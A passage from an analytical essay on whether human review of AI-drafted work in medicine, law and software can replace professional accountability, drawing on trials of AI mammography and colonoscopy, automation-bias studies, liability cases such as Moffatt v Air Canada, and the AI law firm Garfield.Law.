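*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of the trial. The main measure was interval cancers, which are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its aim of ruling out an increase of more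 than 20 per cent, but did not prove a reduction.

Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

These results don't contradict those of Dratsch and colleagues, because MASAI measured how well radiologists and the system worked together, not how often radiologists rejected a wrong prompt. Radiologists may have followed some wrong prompts while the system helped them find a larger number of cancers they would otherwise have missed. Together, they still missed about one cancer in five. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for a cancer that would never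 have harmed them.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence that a well-tested AI system can safely reduce the amount of human checking, because it followed the women long enough to show which cancers everyone had missed. Utah's figures on how often doctors agreed with the prescription system include no comparable follow-up.

The other favourable study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 software developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) completed per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

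Human review could not keep up, and the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so on the face of it, the company's reduction in human supervision did no harm.

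Reverts are an imperfect measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because they miss faults that nobody has noticed or that developers repair without undoing the original change. The researchers estimate that a developer's AI use by April 2026 was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI, though developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-authored change with a fix. The results are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

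Software development is also not a licensed profession, so no developer at the company had to seal the code. A team can often undo a bad change within minutes, but a doctor can't undo a kidney injury that way. The company's experience is therefore weak evidence of how much review a prescription needs.

People also review less in other software projects as they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who contributed the changes, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate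 fell below 30 per cent.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to be able to recognise a bad result without the machine's help. The main evidence that AI use may weaken this ability comes from a Polish study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered only procedures that doctors did without the system, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

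Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

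Other causes are quite possible, because nobody randomly assigned the doctors or patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. The later figure presumably includes those done with AI. Busier doctors may have been less thorough. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier ones.

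Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. He suggested that they may have behaved differently when the AI was unavailable. Lost skill and reduced attention have the same result for the patient but need different remedies, since attention may return quickly while a lost skill needs practice. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when doctors work without it, as HMP Global Learning Network reports.

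AI can improve results even if it weakens unassisted skill. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40 to 55 per cent. Most patients would be better off while the system works. The risk falls on patients whose adenomas the system misses and on anyone examined when it is switched off.

Juniors may never learn to catch AI errors. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and they had presumably gained that experience by reading mammograms themselves. If AI systems take over the routine work, the next generation of reviewers may get less practice.

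Nobody appears to have followed trainees for long enough to know what several years of AI-assisted work would do to their judgement. One randomised trial with about 100 law students is encouraging. Using AI in the early stages of a task did not reduce their later understanding of the law, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, thought AI had helped them understand the legal framework.

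Software engineering students describe the opposite experience in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026). One said that when AI produces a design, "you don't actually see the issues with that design". Some students had no trouble at first despite checking little or nothing, then struggled when the AI could not fix its own errors. The students volunteered these impressions in discussions, and the researchers did not measure how much they had learned.

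Law firms report similar concerns, though again without measurements. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports that a consultancy interviewed 16 senior leaders at commercial firms and concluded that reliance on AI was impairing junior lawyers' judgement. The Solicitors Journal opinion article *Inside the growing judgement gap* argues that British firms are also cutting the senior associates and paralegals who used to catch mistakes. A firm where both happen will have fewer people to review its work, and fewer of its junior lawyers will be able to learn how.

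### When review worked and when it failed

Reviewers seem to do best when they can check an AI system's advice faster than they could do the work themselves. The Los Angeles assistant showed students the exact passage behind each recommendation, and a radiologist can look directly at a spot the system has marked. A diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor may have to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez proposes that this explains the mixed results, but no trial has tested it directly.

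When checking is hard, doctors may also fail to use good advice. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* reports a similar problem among five cardiologists who read 200 heart scans. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of severe heart valve narrowing, and these errors persisted even when the AI system pointed to the right diagnosis.

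Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt can help. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

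The traffic light probably worked better in this trial than it would in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake without such interference, other models often make it too, so the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on AI and medical injuries, summarises earlier research in which automation bias was more likely when people had a heavy workload, a complex task, little time or a lot of trust in the system. A doctor with hundreds of renewals in a queue may face all of these except complexity. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) doubts that a junior lawyer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than doctors who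 knew they were in a study. Neely recommends that firms test this by planting known errors.

Individual reviewers cannot detect some failures, however carefully they work. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor could tell that a single alert was wrong, but measuring how often the model failed required the records of thousands of patients.

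## The argument that supervision can replace accountability

People who rely on a supervising professional rarely spell out why that should be enough. Written out in full, the first substitution claim is an argument with four premises:

1. The reviewer can change or stop the delegate's work.
2. The reviewer can detect the errors that matter.
3. The prospect of consequences for missed errors makes the reviewer careful.
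4. The reviewer can explain the work to a body that judges it.

The conclusion is that the public is protected even if nobody can hold the delegate accountable. The argument works well for an engineer who directs a drafter and recalculates the critical connections. A doctor who approves AI-drafted prescription renewals from a queue may satisfy only the first premise, and even that premise is less certain than it seems.

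### The power to overrule

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can get around by having an official click a button. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from the machine's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but do not define it.

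According to Green, officials in most high-stakes settings already have the power to overrule an algorithm, but they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

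Overruling a system can also create work and legal risk for the reviewer. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool has flagged probable cancer. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they must document the decision and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the tool was right.

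The argument that professionals are paid to make such decisions is fair for a single worrying scan. It is less convincing when a doctor faces the choice hundreds of times a week, and agreeing with the AI takes one click while disagreeing takes ten minutes. A clinic can reduce this problem by making rejection as quick as approval.

Authority is also of little use to someone who cannot tell what is happening. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled and no longer produced enough lift. The plane was at such a steep angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning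 restarted. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Elish calls people in the pilots' position a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing. Years before, an aviation expert had praised an older Airbus for protecting passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

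Elish's evidence is mostly about press coverage and public opinion, not about who ended up liable, and the pattern has exceptions. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction. A doctor who approves a bad renewal is in a weaker position, because an investigator can always point to the phone call the doctor could have made.

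### Finding the errors that matter

In experiments, doctors often missed errors in AI advice. Green offers a reason to expect this, drawing on work from the 1980s about the "ironies of automation". Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than their previous job. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were.

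But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A lawyer who would never have found an obscure precedent can confirm in a minute that it exists. Most of Green's examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot check against a source. His critique is therefore weaker for legal citations than for diagnoses or for renewals that depend on a fact missing from the file. Green also cites one study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

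In several studies that Green cites, explanations from the system made people trust wrong recommendations more, although policymakers often hope that explanations will help. The Los Angeles court assistant probably avoided this problem by showing reviewers the passage in the case file to read for themselves.

A reviewer can also be useful without catching every error. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a system that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases that a person had reviewed.

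Human review probably spared many people a false accusation, though it may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases. To settle a lawsuit, Michigan promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. If those reviewers did no better than the earlier ones, 44 of every 100 people accused would still be innocent.

### Choosing the tool and refusing to sign

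Defenders of the first substitution claim do better to argue that a reviewer can prevent errors without being able to find each one. The reviewer can choose a reliable tool, limit what it does, and refuse to sign if that is not enough. The doctor could have prevented the bad lisinopril renewal without seeing the patient's kidney test, by knowing that dispensing records often lack test results and not using the system for drugs that the kidneys clear.

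Excluding some cases can prevent errors that careful reading would not find. In the earlier example of 10,000 renewals, 40 drafts contained errors that a doctor could discover only by going back to the patient. Suppose 30 of those drafts were for drugs that the kidneys clear, and 1,500 of the renewals were for such drugs. Excluding those 1,500 renewals would prevent the 30 errors without anyone having to detect them, but each excluded renewal would need an ordinary appointment or a doctor's call.

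However, the person who signs often did not choose the tool. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had put such a poor system into use.

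The defence works well for solicitors who run small firms, because they can choose the software. A doctor paid by a company to approve its renewals may only be able to refuse, and could lose the job for refusing. The refusal has some weight because any replacement must also be a licensed doctor, but the company only needs to find one who is willing to sign.

Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it in practice. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Until an agency produces that evidence, Green would assume that human oversight does not work. The public approval step does not carry over to a clinic or law firm, but either could sensibly start from the same assumption.

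### Whether consequences make reviewers careful

Fear of blame gives a reviewer a reason to be careful, but it may also be a reason to agree with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher there. His team asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same but varied whether an AI system was involved and what it had found.

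According to AZmed, which sells AI software for radiology, 72.9 per cent of jurors held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI system had flagged it, and 50.0 per cent did when the system had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. In another version of the brain-bleed case, jurors learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms, and the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the flagged bleed fell to 48.8 per cent.

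These verdicts would give radiologists an incentive to agree with the system whether or not it is right. Overruling the system when it flags a scan would become riskier for them, and missing a bleed that it also missed would become less risky. This is a poor incentive for reviewers, whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a similar concern about biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

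However, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had taken more care. Penn State reports that in a 2026 follow-up using the same hypothetical case, 75 per cent of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the AI system had flagged the scan and the radiologist had looked at it only once. When the radiologist had looked twice, 53 per cent still did. A hospital that records a second look could therefore reduce the risk that its radiologists are blamed, and perhaps protect its patients.

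AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second look would help when the AI system had missed the problem. Neither experiment measured what radiologists do, so the experiments show an incentive that radiologists might face, but not how strongly it affects them.

The threat of a lawsuit also works poorly if it falls on someone who cannot afford the precaution. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the Learned Hand formula, a test of negligence named after an American judge. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

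B < P × L.

Suppose a ten-minute call to the patient's clinic costs $25 of a doctor's time. If 40 renewals in 10,000 contain an error that only such a call would reveal, and one in ten of those errors causes an injury worth $100,000, then the expected harm per renewal, P × L, is 0.0004 × $100,000, or $40. That is more than the call costs, so a clinic that never makes one is negligent by this test. But the doctor with 60 renewals to approve in an afternoon has no time for the calls. The clinic could hire more doctors or pay for access to the records, but the doctor can't do either, even under threat of a lawsuit.

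Htin points out a further problem with systems that detect patterns no human can see. A reviewer practically cannot verify their output, so a court might find that the reviewer was not negligent. A patient who had been relying on the reviewer's liability would then have to find someone else to sue.

### Explaining work that a machine did

A partner who has to explain a trainee's mistake can ask the trainee what happened, but a doctor who asks an AI system about its mistake may get only a plausible story. Christopher Myers, a researcher quoted in Medical Economics, compares what people expect of doctors who use AI to asking pilots to design their own aircraft "while they're flying it".

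But doctors have long relied on equipment they could not build. A doctor who acts on a blood test does not have to explain the chemistry of the analyser, only why it was reasonable to trust the result. A doctor can likewise tell a medical board what evidence there was that the renewal system was reliable, what they checked in this case and why they approved. That is an adequate account of the doctor's own conduct, which is what Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

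It does not explain why the renewal was wrong. If the board asks why the system never requested the date of the last kidney test, the doctor can only guess, while someone at the developer could look it up. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person whose job is to justify a system's decisions needs insight into how it reached them, though not necessarily the power to change them. Without that insight, the person can only make up reasons afterwards.

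### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Lawmakers often require a human in the loop without deciding what the human is for. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, and one person may fill several of them.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example in prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or advice that does not suit the case | Notice a wrong dose |
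| Resilience | Step in or stop the system when it fails | Renew prescriptions by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Tell a patient why the clinic refused her request |
| Dignitary | Make sure a machine does not decide about people alone | Listen to a patient before refusing |
| Accountability | Take legal or moral responsibility | Answer to the medical board |
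| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Appear as "our doctor" on the website |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Approve no more renewals than one doctor can read |
| Warm body | Keep a human in work | Keep a job that software could do |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Put a patient's description into medical terms |

The first substitution claim depends on the same person correcting errors and taking responsibility for those that remain. To correct errors, a doctor needs the means to find them and the power to change the result, whereas taking the blame only requires being there. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes on responsibility without having had any real influence.

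They think it can be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The doctor in the lisinopril case had the power and the judgement but not the information, and probably not the time. One could argue that the arrangement was still fair to the doctor, who agreed to the job and was paid for it, but that would not protect the patient's kidneys.

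Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what role human reviewers are meant to play, or to make companies state it. A company that said its doctors were there to correct errors could then be asked how many they correct. If it could not answer, it would have trouble showing that the doctors were more than stand-ins.

### A perfect checker and a powerless signatory

Two imaginary cases help separate the effects of supervision from those of accountability. In the first, a checker finds and corrects every error in 10,000 AI-drafted renewals but answers to nobody. No board can question it and no patient can sue it. It would correct all 200 of the wrong drafts in the earlier example, so its patients would be safer than those of any real doctor.

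A patient could not tell whether an unaccountable checker was perfect or careless, and if a perfect one began to make mistakes, nobody would have the job of finding out. Outside auditors could remove much of the doubt by planting errors and measuring how many the checker caught. But somebody would still need the authority and the duty to replace it if it failed.

In the second case, a signatory accepts full legal and professional responsibility for every renewal but sees only a box to sign. All 200 errors reach patients. If ten of them cause injuries worth $50,000 each, the signatory owes $500,000, or $50 per renewal. The injured patients receive compensation, but they would have been better off without the injuries. Disciplining the signatory for failing to notice the errors would achieve nothing.

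A signatory who earns $20 per renewal and expects to pay out $50 will demand a safer system or stop signing, if free to refuse. Accountability can therefore improve work that the accountable person cannot see, as long as that person controls whether it goes ahead. A signatory without that control does little more than cover the losses when something goes wrong.

For a routine prescription, a sensible patient who had to choose would take a reviewer who catches every error over someone who will pay for any harm and fix its cause. That supports the first substitution claim in principle, but real reviewers miss many errors, and the more they miss, the more the patient needs someone accountable.

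### Decisions without a right answer

The perfect checker also needs a correct answer to check against. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue that treatment decisions often have no correct answer. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases, but they think choosing a treatment also means judging which risks are worth taking for that patient. For example, a blood thinner makes a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely, so two patients with the same test results may reasonably choose differently.

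Parsons and Rodman conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as owning the risk of a decision and answering for what follows. They add that this ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who signs off without reasoning about the decision would not meet this standard, so Parsons and Rodman would also reject the second substitution claim, that accountability makes close supervision unnecessary.

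Others think the doctor's involvement could make care worse. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports on an August essay in *JAMA* arguing that AI working alone may come to outperform doctors who use AI, at least in some parts of medicine. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel were among those who wrote it, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. If the essay is right, a doctor who reconsiders every AI decision will replace some good decisions with worse ones.

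Parsons and Rodman can answer that a system may be excellent at diagnosis and still fail to identify which risks a patient would rather take. But an AI system could explain the risks and let the patient choose, since she will live with the result. Their claim that clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will answer for the outcome is plausible, but this does not always lead to better decisions. Fear of blame can lead doctors to order tests that patients do not need, and the juror study suggests that it could make them defer to the machine.

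The case for keeping a doctor accountable is strongest when good care means departing from the guidelines. A doctor who stops a recommended drug because it makes a frail patient miserable must be able to defend that decision, and the patient is entitled to know who will defend it. The American College of Physicians takes a middle position. According to epocrates, it would keep autonomous AI rare and limit it to simple, low-risk decisions, with a clinician always available.

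### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly take responsibility for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap* starts from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour well enough to meet that condition. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame. The machine cannot deserve it either, so nobody can fairly be held responsible.

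Appointing a reviewer does not by itself fill the gap, because Matthias's condition applies to reviewers too. A doctor who could not have known about the kidney test did not control that part of the outcome. The patient could blame the doctor whose name is on the renewal, but the doctor would not deserve the blame for that part.

The gap in responsibility is narrower than it first appears, however, because a company that releases a renewal system knowing that it will make some unpredictable errors is responsible for taking that risk. Similarly, someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day is to blame for lighting it, even if they cannot predict which house will catch fire. The law can also require a company to compensate an injured patient whether or not the company deserves blame.

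Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more practical standard with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

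The lisinopril renewal fails the tracking condition. Everyone involved would want failing kidneys to stop the renewal, but the system could not respond to a fact it never received, and a doctor's signature does not change that. Whether the renewal meets the tracing condition depends on who knew what. A doctor who assumed that the records included laboratory results did not understand the system well enough, but a designer who knew they were missing might have understood it, even without knowing about this patient.

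On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. If doctors told the system to block lisinopril renewals for any patient without a recent kidney test, it would respond to their reasons even when no doctor looked at the case. It is harder to say how much the responsible person must understand, since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers. It seems reasonable to require that person to know how the system tends to fail at the task, which testing can show.

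### What accountability does

Accountability includes paying compensation, facing punishment and explaining what went wrong, and different parties can end up doing each. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Elish reports that the car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. According to Htin, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Federal investigators worked out what had gone wrong.

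Supervision can do some of these jobs much better than others.

| Function | What supervision can supply | What still needs someone answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Fewer injuries | Payment for the injuries that still happen |
| Deterrence | A chance that the reviewer will catch careless work | A cost to whoever could have made the system safer |
| Explanation | A record of what the reviewer checked and why they approved | An account of why the system made the error |
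| Correction | Repairs to individual drafts | A duty to repair the system for everyone who uses it |
| Sanction | Rejection of bad work | Loss of money, a contract or a licence |

Supervision is most useful for correcting individual cases, which may matter more to a patient than anything else in the table. But it provides no compensation, and it deters an AI system less than it deters a trainee, who is careful partly because the supervisor may notice mistakes. Even in Mazur, where the court let an unlicensed employee do a solicitor's work, the employee could still face consequences himself.

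Punishing the nearest person can also get in the way of fixing the problem. Crootof and colleagues describe how the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The navigation system let one crew member transfer the steering to another without realising it, and the notice showing who had control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The US Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. The Navy decided to replace the touchscreens with physical wheels and throttles only after surveying its crews.

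The first substitution claim is therefore partly right. Supervision can prevent most of the harm that a delegate's own accountability would have prevented, if the reviewer has the information and time to find the errors that matter and can refuse to release the work. The reviewer's insurance may also cover the remaining harm. But nobody has yet answered for the system's design, and the reviewer usually cannot do so for the developer.

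### Whether a named person makes close supervision unnecessary

Close review is expensive, so a company may prefer to name one accountable person and let them decide how much to check. This has some advantages over a fixed rule. A partner who knows that one type of letter causes all the problems can check every letter of that type and skip the rest, while a rule that requires checking 10 per cent of all letters wastes much of the effort on those that cause none.

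The second substitution claim is most plausible when people discover mistakes quickly and can tell who caused them. If a law firm sues the wrong people for small debts, the partner in charge will hear from them within weeks. But a bad prescription renewal may damage a patient's kidneys over months. She and her doctor may attribute the damage to age, and the person who approved the renewal may never find out.

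A rough calculation shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose a doctor approves 10,000 renewals a year and misses 80 errors. If one in 40 of those errors leads to a complaint, and one complaint in ten to discipline, the doctor can expect to be disciplined about once every five years. An extra minute on each renewal would take 167 hours a year, or about $25,000 at $150 an hour. If that halved the missed errors, it would prevent one disciplinary case every ten years. For a doctor who thought only about money, the extra care would be worthwhile only if being disciplined cost more than $250,000. Losing a licence could easily cost that much, but a reprimand would not.

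Most doctors care about their patients as well as their licences, so they will do better than this calculation suggests. But people underestimate risks that have never harmed them. The engineer whose seal was on the Hyatt drawings and the lawyers who filed invented cases all had a great deal to lose.

A large company has a stronger financial reason to be careful than a single doctor, because it handles enough renewals to see injuries regularly. Its insurer may see even more. Htin suggests that insurers can encourage precautions by charging less to firms that take them. This works only if the insurer can tell which firms take precautions, so somebody still has to measure how well the supervision works.

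In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend naming a person responsible for the whole system, but not as a substitute for review. They also recommend minimum review times for safety-critical decisions, access to the original evidence, and fixed failure thresholds at which the organisation must stop or roll back the system. They call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement.

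Kasneci and Kasneci suggest testing whether oversight is real by measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they catch and how often they overrule the system. They warn that a high approval rate can mean either that the system is good or that nobody is really reviewing it. If the company named someone as accountable without giving them these figures, the budget to hire reviewers and the authority to switch the system off, it would only be deciding in advance whom to blame. A named person who had all three could reasonably decide that some kinds of renewal need no individual check.

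## Making firms, vendors and AI providers answerable

The threat of a penalty cannot help a doctor find a kidney test that never appears on the screen. But the clinic could have paid for access to the lisinopril patient's outside records, and the developer could have made its system prompt for the date of her last test. Lawmakers can hold four kinds of organisation answerable: the firm that employs the reviewer, the vendor that built the system, the organisation that runs it, and a company with its own licence to treat people by AI.

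| Who answers | Preventing the harm | Detecting it | Paying | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's firm | Can give reviewers more time and better records | Sees complaints and can audit its own files | Usually insured | Knows why it trusted the tool, but not why the tool failed |
| The vendor | Can fix the system for every customer | Can compare errors across customers, if they report them | Depends on its size and contracts | Knows the design best |
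| The organisation using the system | Can control the data that goes in, and switch it off | Can follow up its own patients or clients | Often the same company as the firm | Knows how its staff used the system |
| A licensed AI provider | Can change the system and the service around it | Has every case, but little wish to find fault | Insured, perhaps with a cap on damages | Can explain both the design and the decision, if it built the system |

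A clinic is usually both the reviewer's employer and the organisation using the system, but the law attaches different duties to each role.

### The firm and its employees' mistakes

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to compensate people whom its employees injure through negligence at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised those employees well. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, can organise it more safely and is more likely to have the money to pay.

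Vicarious liability applies only when an employee did something wrong. If the doctor who approved the lisinopril renewal acted reasonably on the information available, no employee was negligent, and an AI system is not a person who can be negligent. The patient would have to prove that the clinic itself was at fault, perhaps for using a system without laboratory results to handle drugs that the kidneys clear. Vicarious liability is therefore least useful when the reviewer could not have caught the error.

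Courts could close this gap by treating an AI system's mistake as if an employee had made it. That would be simpler for patients and would make clinics choose their systems carefully, but clinics would also pay for design faults they could not have found.

A firm cannot avoid liability by blaming its AI. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$800, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

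A company has a better chance of avoiding vicarious liability if it does not employ the reviewer. In Barclays Bank v Various Claimants (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for alleged assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because the doctor was in business on his own account. A company that pays independent doctors to approve renewals might try the same argument. American courts sometimes hold a hospital liable for an independent doctor's actions if the patient reasonably believed that the doctor worked there.

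Regulators can also discipline the firm itself. The SRA authorises law firms as well as solicitors, and requires the firms to have compliance officers and insurance. Most American states discipline only individual lawyers, but many license engineering firms. Missouri took away GCE's certificate to practise after the Hyatt collapse. Penalising the firm makes sense when the workload caused the error, since the firm decides how many files each reviewer gets.

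### Garfield, a law firm built around AI

In May 2025 the SRA announced that it had authorised its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law. Garfield guides small and medium-sized businesses through the small claims process, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it started with debts of up to £10,000, and other law firms can offer the service under their own names. Its two founders are Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

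People are more involved in the firm than its description suggests. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain ultimately accountable for the firm under the SRA's rules. The system needs the client's approval before each step and is not allowed to propose case law. Young said at the launch that he would check every output at first and only samples later.

The ban on case law is probably the best of these safeguards, because it keeps invented precedents out of court without relying on anyone to notice them. The client's approval is a weaker check, because a plumber, for example, can confirm that an invoice is unpaid but is unlikely to know whether the legal deadline for the claim has passed.

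In June 2026 Garfield's client, a freelance human resources consultant, won a trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield's AI system had prepared the witness statements, disclosure documents and bundle of papers for the judge, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial in England court*. The other side had a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026).

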